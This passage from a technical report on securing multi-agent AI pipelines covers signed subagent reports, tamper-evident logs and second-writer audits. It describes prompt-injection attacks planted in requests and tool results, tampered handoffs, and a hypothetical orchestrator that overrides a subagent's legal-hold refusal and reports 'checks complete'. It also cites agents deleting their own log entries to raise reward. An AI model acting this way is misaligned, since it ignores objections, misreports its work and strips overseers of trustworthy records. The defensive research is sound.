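Stopping explains much of the safety gain in the other conditions too. With no interference, signed lists led to a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, the same as JSON. The system stopped in another 39.6%. Testing the decisions mostly replaced wrong decisions with no decision, which is worthwhile for an irreversible deletion but not for a routine request.

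### Code against a model as the checker

During the signed-list runs, the researchers also showed the merger's first decisions to a model whose verdict had no effect. Of 61 unsafe decisions made under the false notices, the code caught 78.7% and the model caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions, the code's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the model's. A stronger model or a better prompt might narrow the gap, but the researchers didn't test either. The code's misses came from errors in the list, because it checked each decision against whatever the orchestrator had written there.

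A model checker is especially weak against altered messages. Even when its verdict counted, 52.1% of the runs with an altered handoff ended in an unsafe decision. The checker read the same altered handoff as the merger, so it had no access to the user's original requirements.

Across all conditions, signed lists used 1.25 times as many tokens as JSON, unsigned lists 1.18 times and the model checker 1.51 times. The figure for signed lists is low partly because runs that stop early use few tokens. With no interference, signed lists also used 1.51 times as many tokens as JSON, though most of the extra came from the comparison model, which a real system wouldn't need. The checks in code take microseconds.

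Any change of wording breaks a signature, so summarising could have caused many failures, but only 2.1% of the shortened lists failed the check. The relay had instructions to preserve the format, and a relay that compressed more aggressively would break more signatures.

### Results with other models

Chen and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with three other models. They used 36 of the requests for gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, and only 12 for GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. These are the rates of unsafe decisions:

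| Model | JSON, no interference | Signed list, no interference | JSON, relay alters | Unsigned list, relay alters | Signed list, relay alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2% | 14.6% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.8% | 11.1% | 83.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 91.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 8.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 0% |

The three other models seldom broke a requirement that reached them intact in JSON. For them, the lists did slightly more harm than good when nobody interfered, because the orchestrator sometimes wrote a wrong formula and the code then enforced it. On gpt-oss-20b, correct decisions fell from 97.2% with JSON to 63.9% with signed lists, mainly because the orchestrator produced no usable list for 8 of the 36 requests.

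With these models, tampering is therefore the only reason to sign reports. Chen and colleagues didn't test a flagship model, but a more capable model is unlikely to change the tampering result, because even a merger that reasons well can't recover a requirement that somebody removed from a report before the merger received it.

### Attacks before the signature

A signature protects a text only once it is signed. To show what happens before signing, Chen and colleagues added one line to the request that the orchestrator read, withdrawing a requirement, rewording it or telling the orchestrator to leave it out. The orchestrator then wrote its list, and the harness signed it as usual.

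| Model | Unsafe decisions, no attack | Unsafe decisions, planted line | With the proposed checks | Harmless requests refused by the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 0% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 0% | 22.2% |

All 76 unsafe decisions under this attack followed from a list that was wrong before it was signed, and every signature was valid. The existing rule that each item must quote the request didn't help because the planted line was already part of the request.

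In response, Chen and colleagues proposed eight rules for the step before signing and tested code for six of them on the recorded runs. The code blocked signing if, for example, an item lacked a supporting quotation, a preference appeared as a requirement, or an exception had lost a condition. The most useful rule checked completeness by searching the request for sentences with words such as "must" or "never" and blocking signing if the list did not cover every one. All 76 unsafe decisions broke this rule. Labelling which text came from the user and which came from elsewhere did not change any result.

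The code refused 34 harmless requests across the three models, but only 5 of those runs would have ended correctly without the checks. Another 16 would have ended in an unsafe decision because of the orchestrator's own errors, and 13 would have stopped or failed anyway.

But the 0% is a best case, because the researchers took some of the code's word lists from the same fixed phrases they used in the attacks. An attacker who avoided those words might get through. An attacker might also get through by inducing the orchestrator to quote the right sentence but put the wrong number in the formula, since the code doesn't compare every number with the quotation. B's flag has the same weakness if its statement gives 340 accounts and its count field gives 34, so the harness should compare the two before signing.

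### From requirements to objections

When B objects, the roles are reversed, so B's side signs and the orchestrator is the relay that may alter the text. Chen and colleagues assumed an honest orchestrator, so they didn't test this arrangement, but some of their results should still apply.

Signatures detect altered text just as well in subagent reports, because detection depends on the signature and not on the direction of the message. The researchers altered every handoff in the 79.2% condition, so that figure measures how often an alteration led to an unsafe decision and can't be used to estimate how often orchestrators rewrite objections.

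Stopping on a failed signature should do less harm here than in the experiment, where it ended a legitimate request. If the signature on B's refusal fails, holding C's task is what B asked for anyway, and the harness can often find the original report and continue. But an orchestrator could stall a job by damaging reports on purpose, so the harness should record each failure and who handled the message.

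Code keeps its advantage over a model only for objections that code can test, such as B's refusal. The harness can compare C's deletion list with B's file of 340 account numbers and reject the list if it contains any of them. But if a subagent objects that a letter to customers is misleading, code can't decide whether a new draft solves the problem, so the manager or a model has to.

Attacks are still possible before signing, but they now have to target B. Someone might plant a line in a customer's record claiming that all legal holds on the list have expired. If B believes it, B's side will sign a report with no concerns. The experiment's rates are a poor guide to this risk because the planted line was in the user's own request, which an orchestrator has good reason to obey, whereas B would find the line in data.

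False notices in tool results had much less effect in the experiment. With JSON, a false notice to a worker raised unsafe decisions from 56.2% to 64.6% on Qwen3-8B, and the rates on the other models stayed below 3%. But the merger still had the correct requirement and could overrule the misled worker. If B is the only agent that consults the register, no later agent will correct B.

As a counterpart to the completeness rule, the harness can query the legal hold register itself, count the matching accounts and compare the result with B's report. This check is more reliable than searching a request for words such as "must", because an attacker can't get round it by choosing other words. It works only where B's source is a database that code can query.

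The proposal should change so that the harness signs an objection even when it contains an error. Refusing to sign could suppress the objection, whereas refusing to sign a faulty list of requirements prevents an action. If B reports 340 accounts and the harness counts 338, the harness should sign B's report as written and attach its own count.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on B's flag shows that the text is unchanged and that someone signed it with B's private key, but not which model wrote it. If the law firm replaces B's model with a cheaper one and keeps the key, the signatures remain valid. Racioppi's design therefore ties each agent's identity to a model and version as well as a key. Chen and colleagues propose rules that would add a hash of the original request to the signed record. For B, the equivalent is a hash of its instruction, which would reveal whether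 someone later changed the account of what B had to check.

The signature also cannot show that B's count is right, that B raised every concern it had, or that refusing the whole list was sensible. Racioppi makes a similar point about signed permissions, which limit an agent's "authority, not judgment." For example, C may have permission to delete an account that it would be foolish to delete.

The wording on the manager's screen should reflect these limits. "Verified" could suggest that someone has confirmed the 340 legal holds. "Unchanged since subagent B's report was signed" is longer, but it describes only what the software has checked.

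## Keeping an append-only log

Each signature protects a single report, so signatures can't show whether a report is missing or whether B objected before C deleted the accounts. An append-only log covers the entire run by linking each entry to the ones before it.

Suppose the company ran the account deletion with a log but no gate, so C deleted all 12,000 accounts. Months later, a court asks why the company destroyed evidence, and an administrator who controls the log wants to remove B's refusal from it.

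### A hash chain over eight entries

The harness wrote eight entries during the run, and each one stores the hash of the entry before it:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager orders the deletion of inactive accounts | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | The orchestrator asks A to list them | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | A lists 12,000 accounts | 7be0 | 19d5 |
| 4 | The orchestrator asks B to check the list | 19d5 | c07e |
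| 5 | B refuses, because 340 accounts are under legal hold | c07e | 61d8 |
| 6 | The orchestrator tells C to delete all 12,000 | 61d8 | f2a3 |
| 7 | C deletes 12,000 accounts | f2a3 | 38b6 |
| 8 | The orchestrator reports "12,000 inactive accounts removed; checks complete." | 38b6 | d59f |

(Real hashes are longer. SHA-256, the usual formula, produces 64 characters.)

The hash of entry *n* is *h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁), where H is the hash function, *e*ₙ is the entry's content, and ‖ means joining the two. Entry 1 has no predecessor, so it uses zeros in place of the previous hash. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash and compares it with the copy in the next entry.

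That check exposes simple tampering with entry 5:

- If the administrator changes 340 to 34, entry 5 gets a new hash, but entry 6 still stores 61d8.
- If the administrator removes entry 5, entry 6 comes straight after entry 4. It still stores 61d8, but entry 4's hash is c07e.
- If the administrator moves entry 5 to after entry 7, so that B seems to have objected too late, three links break: from 4 to 6, from 7 to 5, and from 5 to 8.

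### What a bare chain misses

The administrator can change the last entry because no later entry would expose the change. The administrator can also delete entries 5 to 8, because the remaining four still form a valid chain. The job then appears to have stopped while B was checking the list. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. They consider it realistic because an intruder often wants to erase the most recent entries first.

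Rewriting is just as easy. The hash formula is public, so the administrator can alter entry 5, recompute the hashes of entries 5 to 8 in well under a second, and produce a log that passes every check. Abak (2026) points out in *AIREP* that an attacker can fabricate an entire unsigned chain that is internally consistent.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these weaknesses on a log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an entry at ten positions, and a bare chain exposed the change at nine of them but missed it at the last entry. It also missed all ten forks, in which a second recorder continued the log with a different history. These results follow from the design. The edits left the later hashes unchanged, and an attacker who recomputed those hashes would have avoided detection by the bare chain at every position.

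Secret keys make a log harder to rewrite. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a scheme in which the logging machine shares a starting key with a trusted server and adds a tag to each entry, much like the HMAC tags for reports. After each entry, the machine runs the key through a one-way function to get the next key, then erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at entry 7 gets the current key but can't work backwards to the key for entry 5. According to Schneier and Kelsey, the intruder can't modify or destroy the earlier entries without being detected.

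Ma and Tsudik found that an intruder can still truncate the log by deleting entries the server hasn't received, because the server has no count to check against. Their scheme combines every entry's signature into one running signature and erases the individual ones, so an intruder can't remove the latest entries' signatures from it. No scheme of this kind protects entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

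### The same entries in a Merkle tree

A chain is also slow to check. To verify entry 5 against the latest hash, the court would need every later entry as well, and in a busy system there could be millions. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root:

```text
                         root
                  /                \
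             m1-4                    m5-8
           /      \                /      \
        m1-2      m3-4          m5-6      m7-8
        /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
       m1  m2    m3  m4        m5  m6    m7  m8
```

Here m5 is the hash of entry 5, m5-6 is the hash of m5 and m6 joined together, and so on. Changing any entry changes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the tree with a given root. For entry 5 it consists of three hashes: m6, m7-8 and m1-4. The court's software computes the rest:

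```text
m5   = hash(entry 5)
m5-6 = hash(m5, m6)
m5-8 = hash(m5-6, m7-8)
root = hash(m1-4, m5-8)
```

If the result matches a root that the court trusts, B's refusal was in the log exactly as shown. The court doesn't have to read the other seven entries, which may be confidential.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for a tree of 2ᵏ entries has *k* hashes, so a log of about a million entries (2²⁰) needs 20, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

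A consistency proof compares two versions of the log and shows that the newer one only adds entries. Suppose the manager's software saved the root after entry 6, when B had refused and the orchestrator had told C to go ahead. Two days later it receives the root for all eight entries, together with m1-4, m5-6 and m7-8. It makes two calculations:

```text
old root = hash(m1-4, m5-6)
new root = hash(m1-4, hash(m5-6, m7-8))
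```

If both results match, the first six entries are unchanged. If the administrator rewrote entry 5 in the meantime, nobody can feasibly find three hashes that satisfy both equations. The check also detects truncation, because a log of four entries can't be a later version of a log of six.

### Anchors and witnesses

If the administrator supplies both the log and the root, these proofs can't show the court whether the log was altered. The company therefore has to anchor the log, which means regularly giving the log's head to someone the administrator doesn't control. The head is the latest root, or the latest hash in a chain, plus the number of entries.

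A time-stamping authority can sign the head with the current date. This shows that the entries existed by then, but not when each was written. To prove that B objected before C deleted anything, the company needs a timestamp between entries 5 and 7.

A witness is an outside party that countersigns the head. Before signing, it should ask for a consistency proof from the last head it signed, and refuse to sign if the proof fails. In Abak's design, the witness signs the chain's identity and length, the position and hash of its latest record, and the time. The reader must already have accepted the witness as independent, because different keys alone prove little when one party can own several.

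Witnesses also expose a log that shows different histories to different readers, which cryptographers call equivocation. The company could show the manager a log with B's refusal and the court a log without it, each with valid proofs. If both readers compare heads for the same number of entries, they will notice the difference. But they may never meet, so a company could use three witnesses and require signatures from two. Two conflicting logs would then need four signatures, so at least one of the three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Abak warns that a dishonest witness might sign both, which is a reason to choose witnesses with no common employer or supplier.

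Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their log on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. With anchoring, their verifier exposed all ten forks. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine measured amounts of computation with assumed prices.

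Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public chain lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand on whom to trust. That advantage is limited, because the parties still have to know which account on the chain belongs to the recorder. The researchers also didn't test any alternative to a blockchain, though they accept that a timestamp or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already have a contract and can name a witness in it, as the manager's company and the law firm can.

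The interval between anchors matters more than the technology. If the harness anchors entries in groups of 100 and logs one event per second, an intruder can still rewrite up to 100 seconds of history. The account deletion has only eight entries, so it could finish before the first anchor. In addition to its regular schedule, the harness should anchor immediately after any blocking flag and before any irreversible action.

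### From time-stamps to certificate logs

Most of these ideas predate AI agents by decades. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta wanted a digital equivalent of a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages. Each certificate from their time-stamping service included data from the previous one, so the service couldn't insert a backdated document later. They thought the service could still cheat only by making a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

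Their alternative was an early form of witnessing. The document's hash determines which *k* other users must sign it. If a fraction *ε* of users are dishonest, a forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ documents before finding one whose signers are all dishonest. With half the users dishonest and 40 signers, that is about a trillion attempts.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) then added trees, which reduced the space needed to store the certificates and the work needed to check them. According to Ma and Tsudik, Bellare and Yee (1997) were the first to define the protection of entries made before a break-in. Schneier and Kelsey built a similar system. Zhang recounts that in 2009 Crosby and Wallach designed a tree-based log that needed only about 3 KB of proof for 80 million events.

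Certificate Transparency put such trees into wide use. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and Certificate Transparency records those certificates in public logs so that site owners can discover wrongly issued ones. Zhang says the system now protects billions of certificates.

### Signed statements and receipts in RFC 9943

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a general version of this approach as RFC 9943. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define an architecture called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. They wrote it for software supply chains, where one company might state that it has scanned a program for malware. The service that keeps the log doesn't need to understand the statements, so a law firm could use it for B's flag:

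1. The firm signs B's flag, which makes it a signed statement. If the flag is confidential, the firm can sign a statement that contains only its hash.
2. The firm sends the statement to a transparency service, the operator of the log.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of admission rules that it must also publish in the log.
4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof of inclusion.
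5. The firm attaches the receipt to the flag and sends both to the manager's company.

The manager's software can check the receipt with the service's public key, without contacting the service. An auditor with access to the log can replay all of it and confirm it matches the receipts. The firm can also register the same flag with several services, so the evidence doesn't depend on one operator.

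RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard that represents the consensus of the task force, but its guarantees are modest. Registering a statement, like signing it, doesn't make it accurate, and an issuer can register some statements and withhold others. The log may also list statements in a different order from the one in which issuers signed them, unless the service's policy rules that out, so a flag that appears after the deletion may have existed before it.

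Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. For concern flags, that advice should apply only to approvals. C's deletion tool can require a receipt for B's approval, but a refusal should stop C even without one.

### Designs for AI agents

Several 2026 designs apply these methods to agents. Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, is meant to settle disputes between organisations. Abak's AIREP is an experimental record format that separates a decision from its consequences. Zhang's PunkGo is for people who run agents on their own computers.

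| | Agent Flight Recorder | AIREP | PunkGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it logs | Each action, from the proposed tool call to its effects, with checks, approvals and delegation | Decisions, instructions, executions and observed effects, as separate records | Each time an agent reads, creates, changes or runs something |
| Who holds the log | The operator, with anchors on a public blockchain | Whoever produces the records, with an optional outside witness | The user, on the user's own machine |
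| Overhead | Median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging | Not measured | Median below 1.3 milliseconds per action |
| Main stated limit | Doesn't record actions that bypass it | A producer can sign a false report | Anyone with full administrator rights can rebuild the log |

Agent Flight Recorder took some 30 milliseconds on about one event in a hundred, well above its median, because it signs an anchor at the end of each group. A production version could do the signing in the background. The main tests used artificial workloads, with a small check on 38 events from real programming runs.

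AIREP suits the account deletion best. B's refusal would be a Decision record with the instruction "block", the order to C a Control record, and the deletion an Execution record. A later check of the database would produce an Effect record. Each Control record includes the hash of the authorised action, and each Execution record includes the hash of the action carried out. If the manager authorised 11,660 deletions and C made 12,000, the two hashes would differ. AIREP also doesn't treat a missing record as evidence that C did nothing. But outside developers have tested only a producer for an older version and a verifier for a newer one, so nobody outside the project has shown the two working together.

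None of the three designs has a dedicated place for a subagent's objection. Agent Flight Recorder could store B's words only as the output of a task, and it deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. A developer who adopts one of these designs should add the concern flag as its own type of entry.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such logs, with chained records and optional signatures. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the task force, and it doesn't have the standing of RFC 9943. The March 2026 version lists an expiry date of 29 September 2026. Records in this format can mark a decision as "reject" and an outcome as "denied", but they store inputs, outputs and reasoning only as hashes. Someone who already had the text of B's refusal could therefore check it against the log, but the manager couldn't read that text there.

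### When an entry counts as saved

A program that writes to a file usually hands the data to the operating system, which stores it on disk a little later. If the machine crashes or loses power in between, the entry is lost. The harness could tell C to start and then lose the only record of B's refusal.

In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured how much logging slows down when workers wait for the system to confirm writes to storage. The prototype returns a signed receipt for each record, with a field that shows whether the system had confirmed the write. With four parallel workers on one Apple computer, the median time per record was 0.14 milliseconds without waiting and 16 milliseconds with waiting. Throughput fell from about 27,000 records per second to about 240. Much of the delay came from workers queuing for a single log, since one worker alone needed about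 4 milliseconds.

Those delays would matter in a busy web service but hardly in a delegated job, where each model call can take seconds. The harness should wait for confirmation after every flag and before every irreversible action, but it can save routine entries without waiting. If a write fails, the harness should fail closed, as Beshane's prototype does. Confirmation only means that the entry was saved on one machine. A disk failure or an administrator can still destroy the log, so the company needs a copy elsewhere. An anchor can't replace that copy, because nobody can recover B's words from a hash.

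### Format changes that look like tampering

Suppose the company adds a "severity" field to its log format a year after the deletion. The new software opens entry 5, fills in the missing field with an empty value, and hashes the result. The new hash doesn't match the stored one, so the software reports tampering, as it does for every other old entry. After a few of these false alarms, staff will stop investigating reports of tampering.

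It's safer to keep the old entries' original bytes and hash those than to convert the entries and recompute their hashes. Recomputing would stop the alarm, but it would also give the administrator a chance to rewrite B's refusal. AIREP includes the version number in each hash and checks old records under their old rules. If a new format needs a new log, the new log's first entry should include the old log's final head. Developers should also run each new version of the checking software on an old log before releasing it.

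### Personal data and deletion

Privacy law can require a company to erase personal data, which an append-only log doesn't allow. B's statement that 340 of 12,000 accounts are under legal hold names nobody, so it can stay in the log as plain text. The 340 account numbers are already in a separate file, so the log needs only the hash in B's flag.

A plain hash can still reveal the data. If account numbers have eight digits, there are only 100 million possibilities, and a computer can hash them all within minutes and find any that match. Abak warns that any guessable content has this problem. To prevent it, the program usually adds a salt, a long random value, to the data before hashing and stores the salt with the file. Once the company deletes both the file and the salt, nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash.

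Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event's content with its own key, so the company can give the court only the key to entry 5. The system derives the keys for each group of events from that group's master key. To erase an event permanently, the company has to destroy or replace that master key as well as destroy the event's key, because otherwise it could derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this satisfies European data protection law.

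Sharif proposes tombstones, which are records that replace a deleted entry but keep its original hash. Checking software detects the break in the chain at that point and accepts it. The administrator could exploit this by replacing B's refusal with a tombstone that cites a privacy request. If a company uses tombstones, each one should require a signed authorisation from someone other than the administrator, recorded in a new entry at the end of the log. Keeping personal data in a separate file avoids the problem, because the company can delete the file without changing the chain.

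### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A system that deletes inactive customer accounts would probably fall outside that category. For systems within it, three provisions matter:

- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
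- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't prescribe a blockchain or any other cryptographic protection. An ordinary file that an administrator can edit could meet the wording, but it would be weaker evidence in a dispute. The articles also don't mention subagents' objections, so a compliant log might not contain B's refusal.

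Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Zhang and Sharif both use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not from technical papers written in early 2026.

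Six months is short for a log that may serve as evidence. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and estimates that an agent writing 10,000 records a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 GB in that time, so storage is rarely a reason to delete early. In the account deletion case, the company should keep B's flag and its evidence for at least as long as the legal holds last. It also has to keep the anchored heads and the public keys.

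## Detecting concerns that were left out of the record

The log of the account deletion shows if an administrator removes B's refusal after the harness has saved and anchored it, but not if the harness never saves the refusal. In that case, the log has seven entries instead of eight, and the order to C directly follows the order to B. Every hash matches, and an outside witness will countersign the log, because nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it.

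Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures, hash chains and anchors can't show that a log is complete. The proof is about actions missing from an agent's own log, but the same reasoning applies to objections. If B objects and the harness leaves the objection out, the log can be identical to one from a run in which B had no objection. Anyone who sees only the log has to reach the same conclusion about both runs, so they can't conclude that nothing was left out.

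Concerns can be left out of a record accidentally or deliberately. Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that ordinary logging software loses records without any attacker. Theodoro also cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked, and did so unprompted when deleting them raised their reward.

A log can also include a statement that it is complete. According to *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the latest revision of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* adds signed statements of this kind. If the harness signs such a statement about its own log, the manager still has no independent evidence that the log is complete.

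### Counting attempts and outcomes

One way to find a missing entry is to record the start of each task separately from its result, then look for starts without results. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) applies this idea to AI services that generate text or images. Like Sharif's proposal, it is an individual Internet-Draft, last revised in October 2026. Kamimura wants outsiders to be able to check whether a company refused the harmful requests it says it refused.

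The service writes an ATTEMPT record when it receives a request, before it evaluates whether the request is safe. It then writes one of three outcomes: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something broke. Every ATTEMPT must have exactly one outcome, so the totals must satisfy:

|ATTEMPT| = |DENY| + |GENERATE| + |ERROR|

Suppose the company treats each subagent's task as a request, and the harness fails to log B's refusal:

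| Task | ATTEMPT | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A lists the accounts | Logged | GENERATE |
| B checks the list | Logged | None |
| C deletes the accounts | Logged | GENERATE |

There are three attempts but only two outcomes (0 + 2 + 0), so the equation fails. Each outcome identifies its attempt, so an auditor can see that B's attempt has none. B might still be working, so the check also needs a deadline.

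A checking program has to match each attempt to its outcome, because the totals can agree even when an outcome is missing. If the harness logged C's outcome twice and B's not at all, there would still be three attempts and three outcomes. Kamimura therefore also forbids two outcomes for one attempt.

The count has limits, two of which Kamimura states. If the service never logs an ATTEMPT, the count finds no missing outcome. If someone removes B's ATTEMPT together with its DENY, the remaining two attempts have two outcomes and the log passes. An anchored log exposes that removal only if the harness saved both records before the anchor. A false outcome also passes, because a GENERATE record for B would balance the count as well as a DENY.

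Kamimura knows of no outside implementation. The draft also makes the reason for a refusal optional, so a valid DENY record might not mention the 340 accounts.

### Counting subagents' answers

Kamimura wrote the rule for requests to generate content and refers readers to a separate draft on refusals by agents. It fits B badly, because B refuses in a complete, successfully generated answer that a harness could reasonably log as GENERATE. The following adaptation for subagents is an original proposal and isn't part of Kamimura's draft. It counts answers to the question of whether the subagent has any concerns:

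| Entry | When the harness writes it |
|---|---|
| ASSIGNED | Before it sends a subagent its instruction |
| CONCERNS | The subagent raised at least one flag; the entry lists the identifier of each |
| NO_CONCERNS | The subagent answered that it had none |
| NO_ANSWER | The subagent crashed, or gave no readable answer even after a second request |

Each ASSIGNED entry must have exactly one matching entry of the other three types. A complete log of the account deletion has three ASSIGNED entries, one CONCERNS entry for B, and one NO_CONCERNS entry each for A and C. If C later discovers that it deleted an active customer's account, the harness logs its warning as an additional entry, which doesn't affect the count.

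The harness should number the tasks and log the final total when the job ends. If someone removes both of B's entries, the log jumps from task 1 to task 3. The nonces in signed reports already let the harness notice a missing report during the run. The task numbers and total let an auditor repeat the check months later.

Numbering works only if every task gets a number. Theodoro tested a similar counter on recorded agent runs with simulated losses. When the logs lost records one at a time, the counter's estimated range included the true number of actions in 94% of trials. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway that assigned the numbers, the figure fell to 0.2%. It was zero when the logs lost records in blocks of 12, partly because the method has to estimate how many records are missing after the last surviving one. Logging the final total makes that estimate unnecessary, but it doesn't help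 with tasks that never got a number.

Theodoro's main method estimates the number of missing actions from the overlap between incomplete logs, without needing a counter. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The first log contains 80% of the actions in the second (48 of 60), so it probably contains about 80% of all actions, which puts the total at 100. Together the two logs contain 92 different actions, so about eight are probably missing from both.

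In a live test with logging software that kept stopping and restarting, the method's estimated range included the true count in 269 of 277 valid runs, but this required a record of the environment's final state, such as the contents of a database. With only the two message logs, the range included the true count in 10 of the 277 runs.

That dependence makes the method unsuitable for detecting omitted objections. Unlike a deletion, B's refusal leaves no trace in the customer database, so the company can find a missing refusal only if it has a separate record of what B said.

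### Choosing a second writer

A second writer can keep such a record outside the harness. Zhao illustrates the benefit with a fictional company whose agent sends documents by email. The agent's signed log passes every check but lists only three emails to outsiders, while the company's mail gateway lists four.

The mismatch could mean that the log dropped an entry, the agent sent the email outside its logged path, or a person used the same account. Zhao concludes that the gateway should also record which program sent each email. A second writer for subagents likewise needs to record the task and subagent for each message.

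In the account deletion, several systems could keep a second record:

| Second writer | What it records | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy, meaning a program that relays all traffic between the harness and the models | Every request to a model and every reply | The harness left out B's refusal |
| The legal hold register | Every lookup and its result | B looked up 500 accounts and reported checking 12,000 |
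| The customer database | Every deletion | C deleted 12,000 accounts when the manager had approved 11,660 |

Only the proxy's records would contain B's refusal itself. Zhao recommends that companies name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely compare that writer's records with the agent's.

### What current harnesses record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of a second writer. The study was first published in September and extended in November. Its title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove what happened.

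Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept append-only logs that only the framework wrote, and the other thirteen kept nothing similar. A language model made these judgements and had to cite files and line numbers. A model from another company also found no such record in any of the 16. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The sample left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

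The researchers then modified aider, a coding harness, to write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a claim that the model had rerun all the tests and that they had passed. The harness also computed a hash chain over its record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs.

The unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, also lost information. It accepts one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several in one reply, or added a setting that SWE-agent didn't allow, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for another. It saved neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the saved record lacked at least one tool call, and 37 of 412 calls (9%) were missing. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 had faults that could mislead a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

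B's refusal could disappear the same way. If B objects in prose and the harness requires JSON, the harness may discard the reply and repeat the request, and B may answer the second time without repeating its objection. The copy-and-gate procedure also repeats its request when it can't parse B's concern field, so it should save the original reply before it does.

### Whether readers notice a false record

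If careful readers could spot a false record, a second writer would be less necessary. Dai and colleagues tested whether they can, using 115 records of programming runs. They copied each record and either removed one entry, rewrote one or added a false one. Three models and 20 people then judged the originals and copies without knowing which was which. Three of the 20 people judged each record, and the majority decided.

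| Reader | Altered records called altered | Records with a removed entry called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 35% | 10% |

False alarms matter as much as detections. Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also called two in five clean records altered. DeepSeek was about as likely to call a record altered when it was clean as when an entry had been removed, so its judgement didn't help find omissions.

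The researchers refined their alteration method until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, could no longer reliably pick the altered one. Readers would probably catch clumsier tampering more often. But a harness that leaves out B's refusal as it writes the record leaves no signs of editing, because it never changes an existing text.

The test with the modified aider comes closer to that situation. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude doubted all 14 records that contained the invented claim about tests. DeepSeek doubted 11 of those 14, the same number as for honest records, so it couldn't tell the two apart. An invented claim can conflict with the rest of the record, but a missing reply may leave no trace.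 Newer models might notice more inconsistencies, but Zhao's argument applies to any reader when the record has none.

A reader's confidence in the evidence is also a poor guide to how strong the evidence is. The same models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. They reported that 87% to 96% of the passages they cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, but only 41% to 69% did by the researchers' rule. An auditor who asks a model to review B's record could therefore get a correct account of the job with unjustified confidence in the evidence.

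### The two-way comparison

Dai and colleagues placed their second writer at two points that a harness can't avoid. A proxy logged everything the harness and the model sent each other, and a separate monitor logged every program the agent started and every file it changed. Both wrote to an append-only ledger outside the harness. In the strictest tests, the proxy was the harness's only connection to the outside, so the harness couldn't call a model unobserved.

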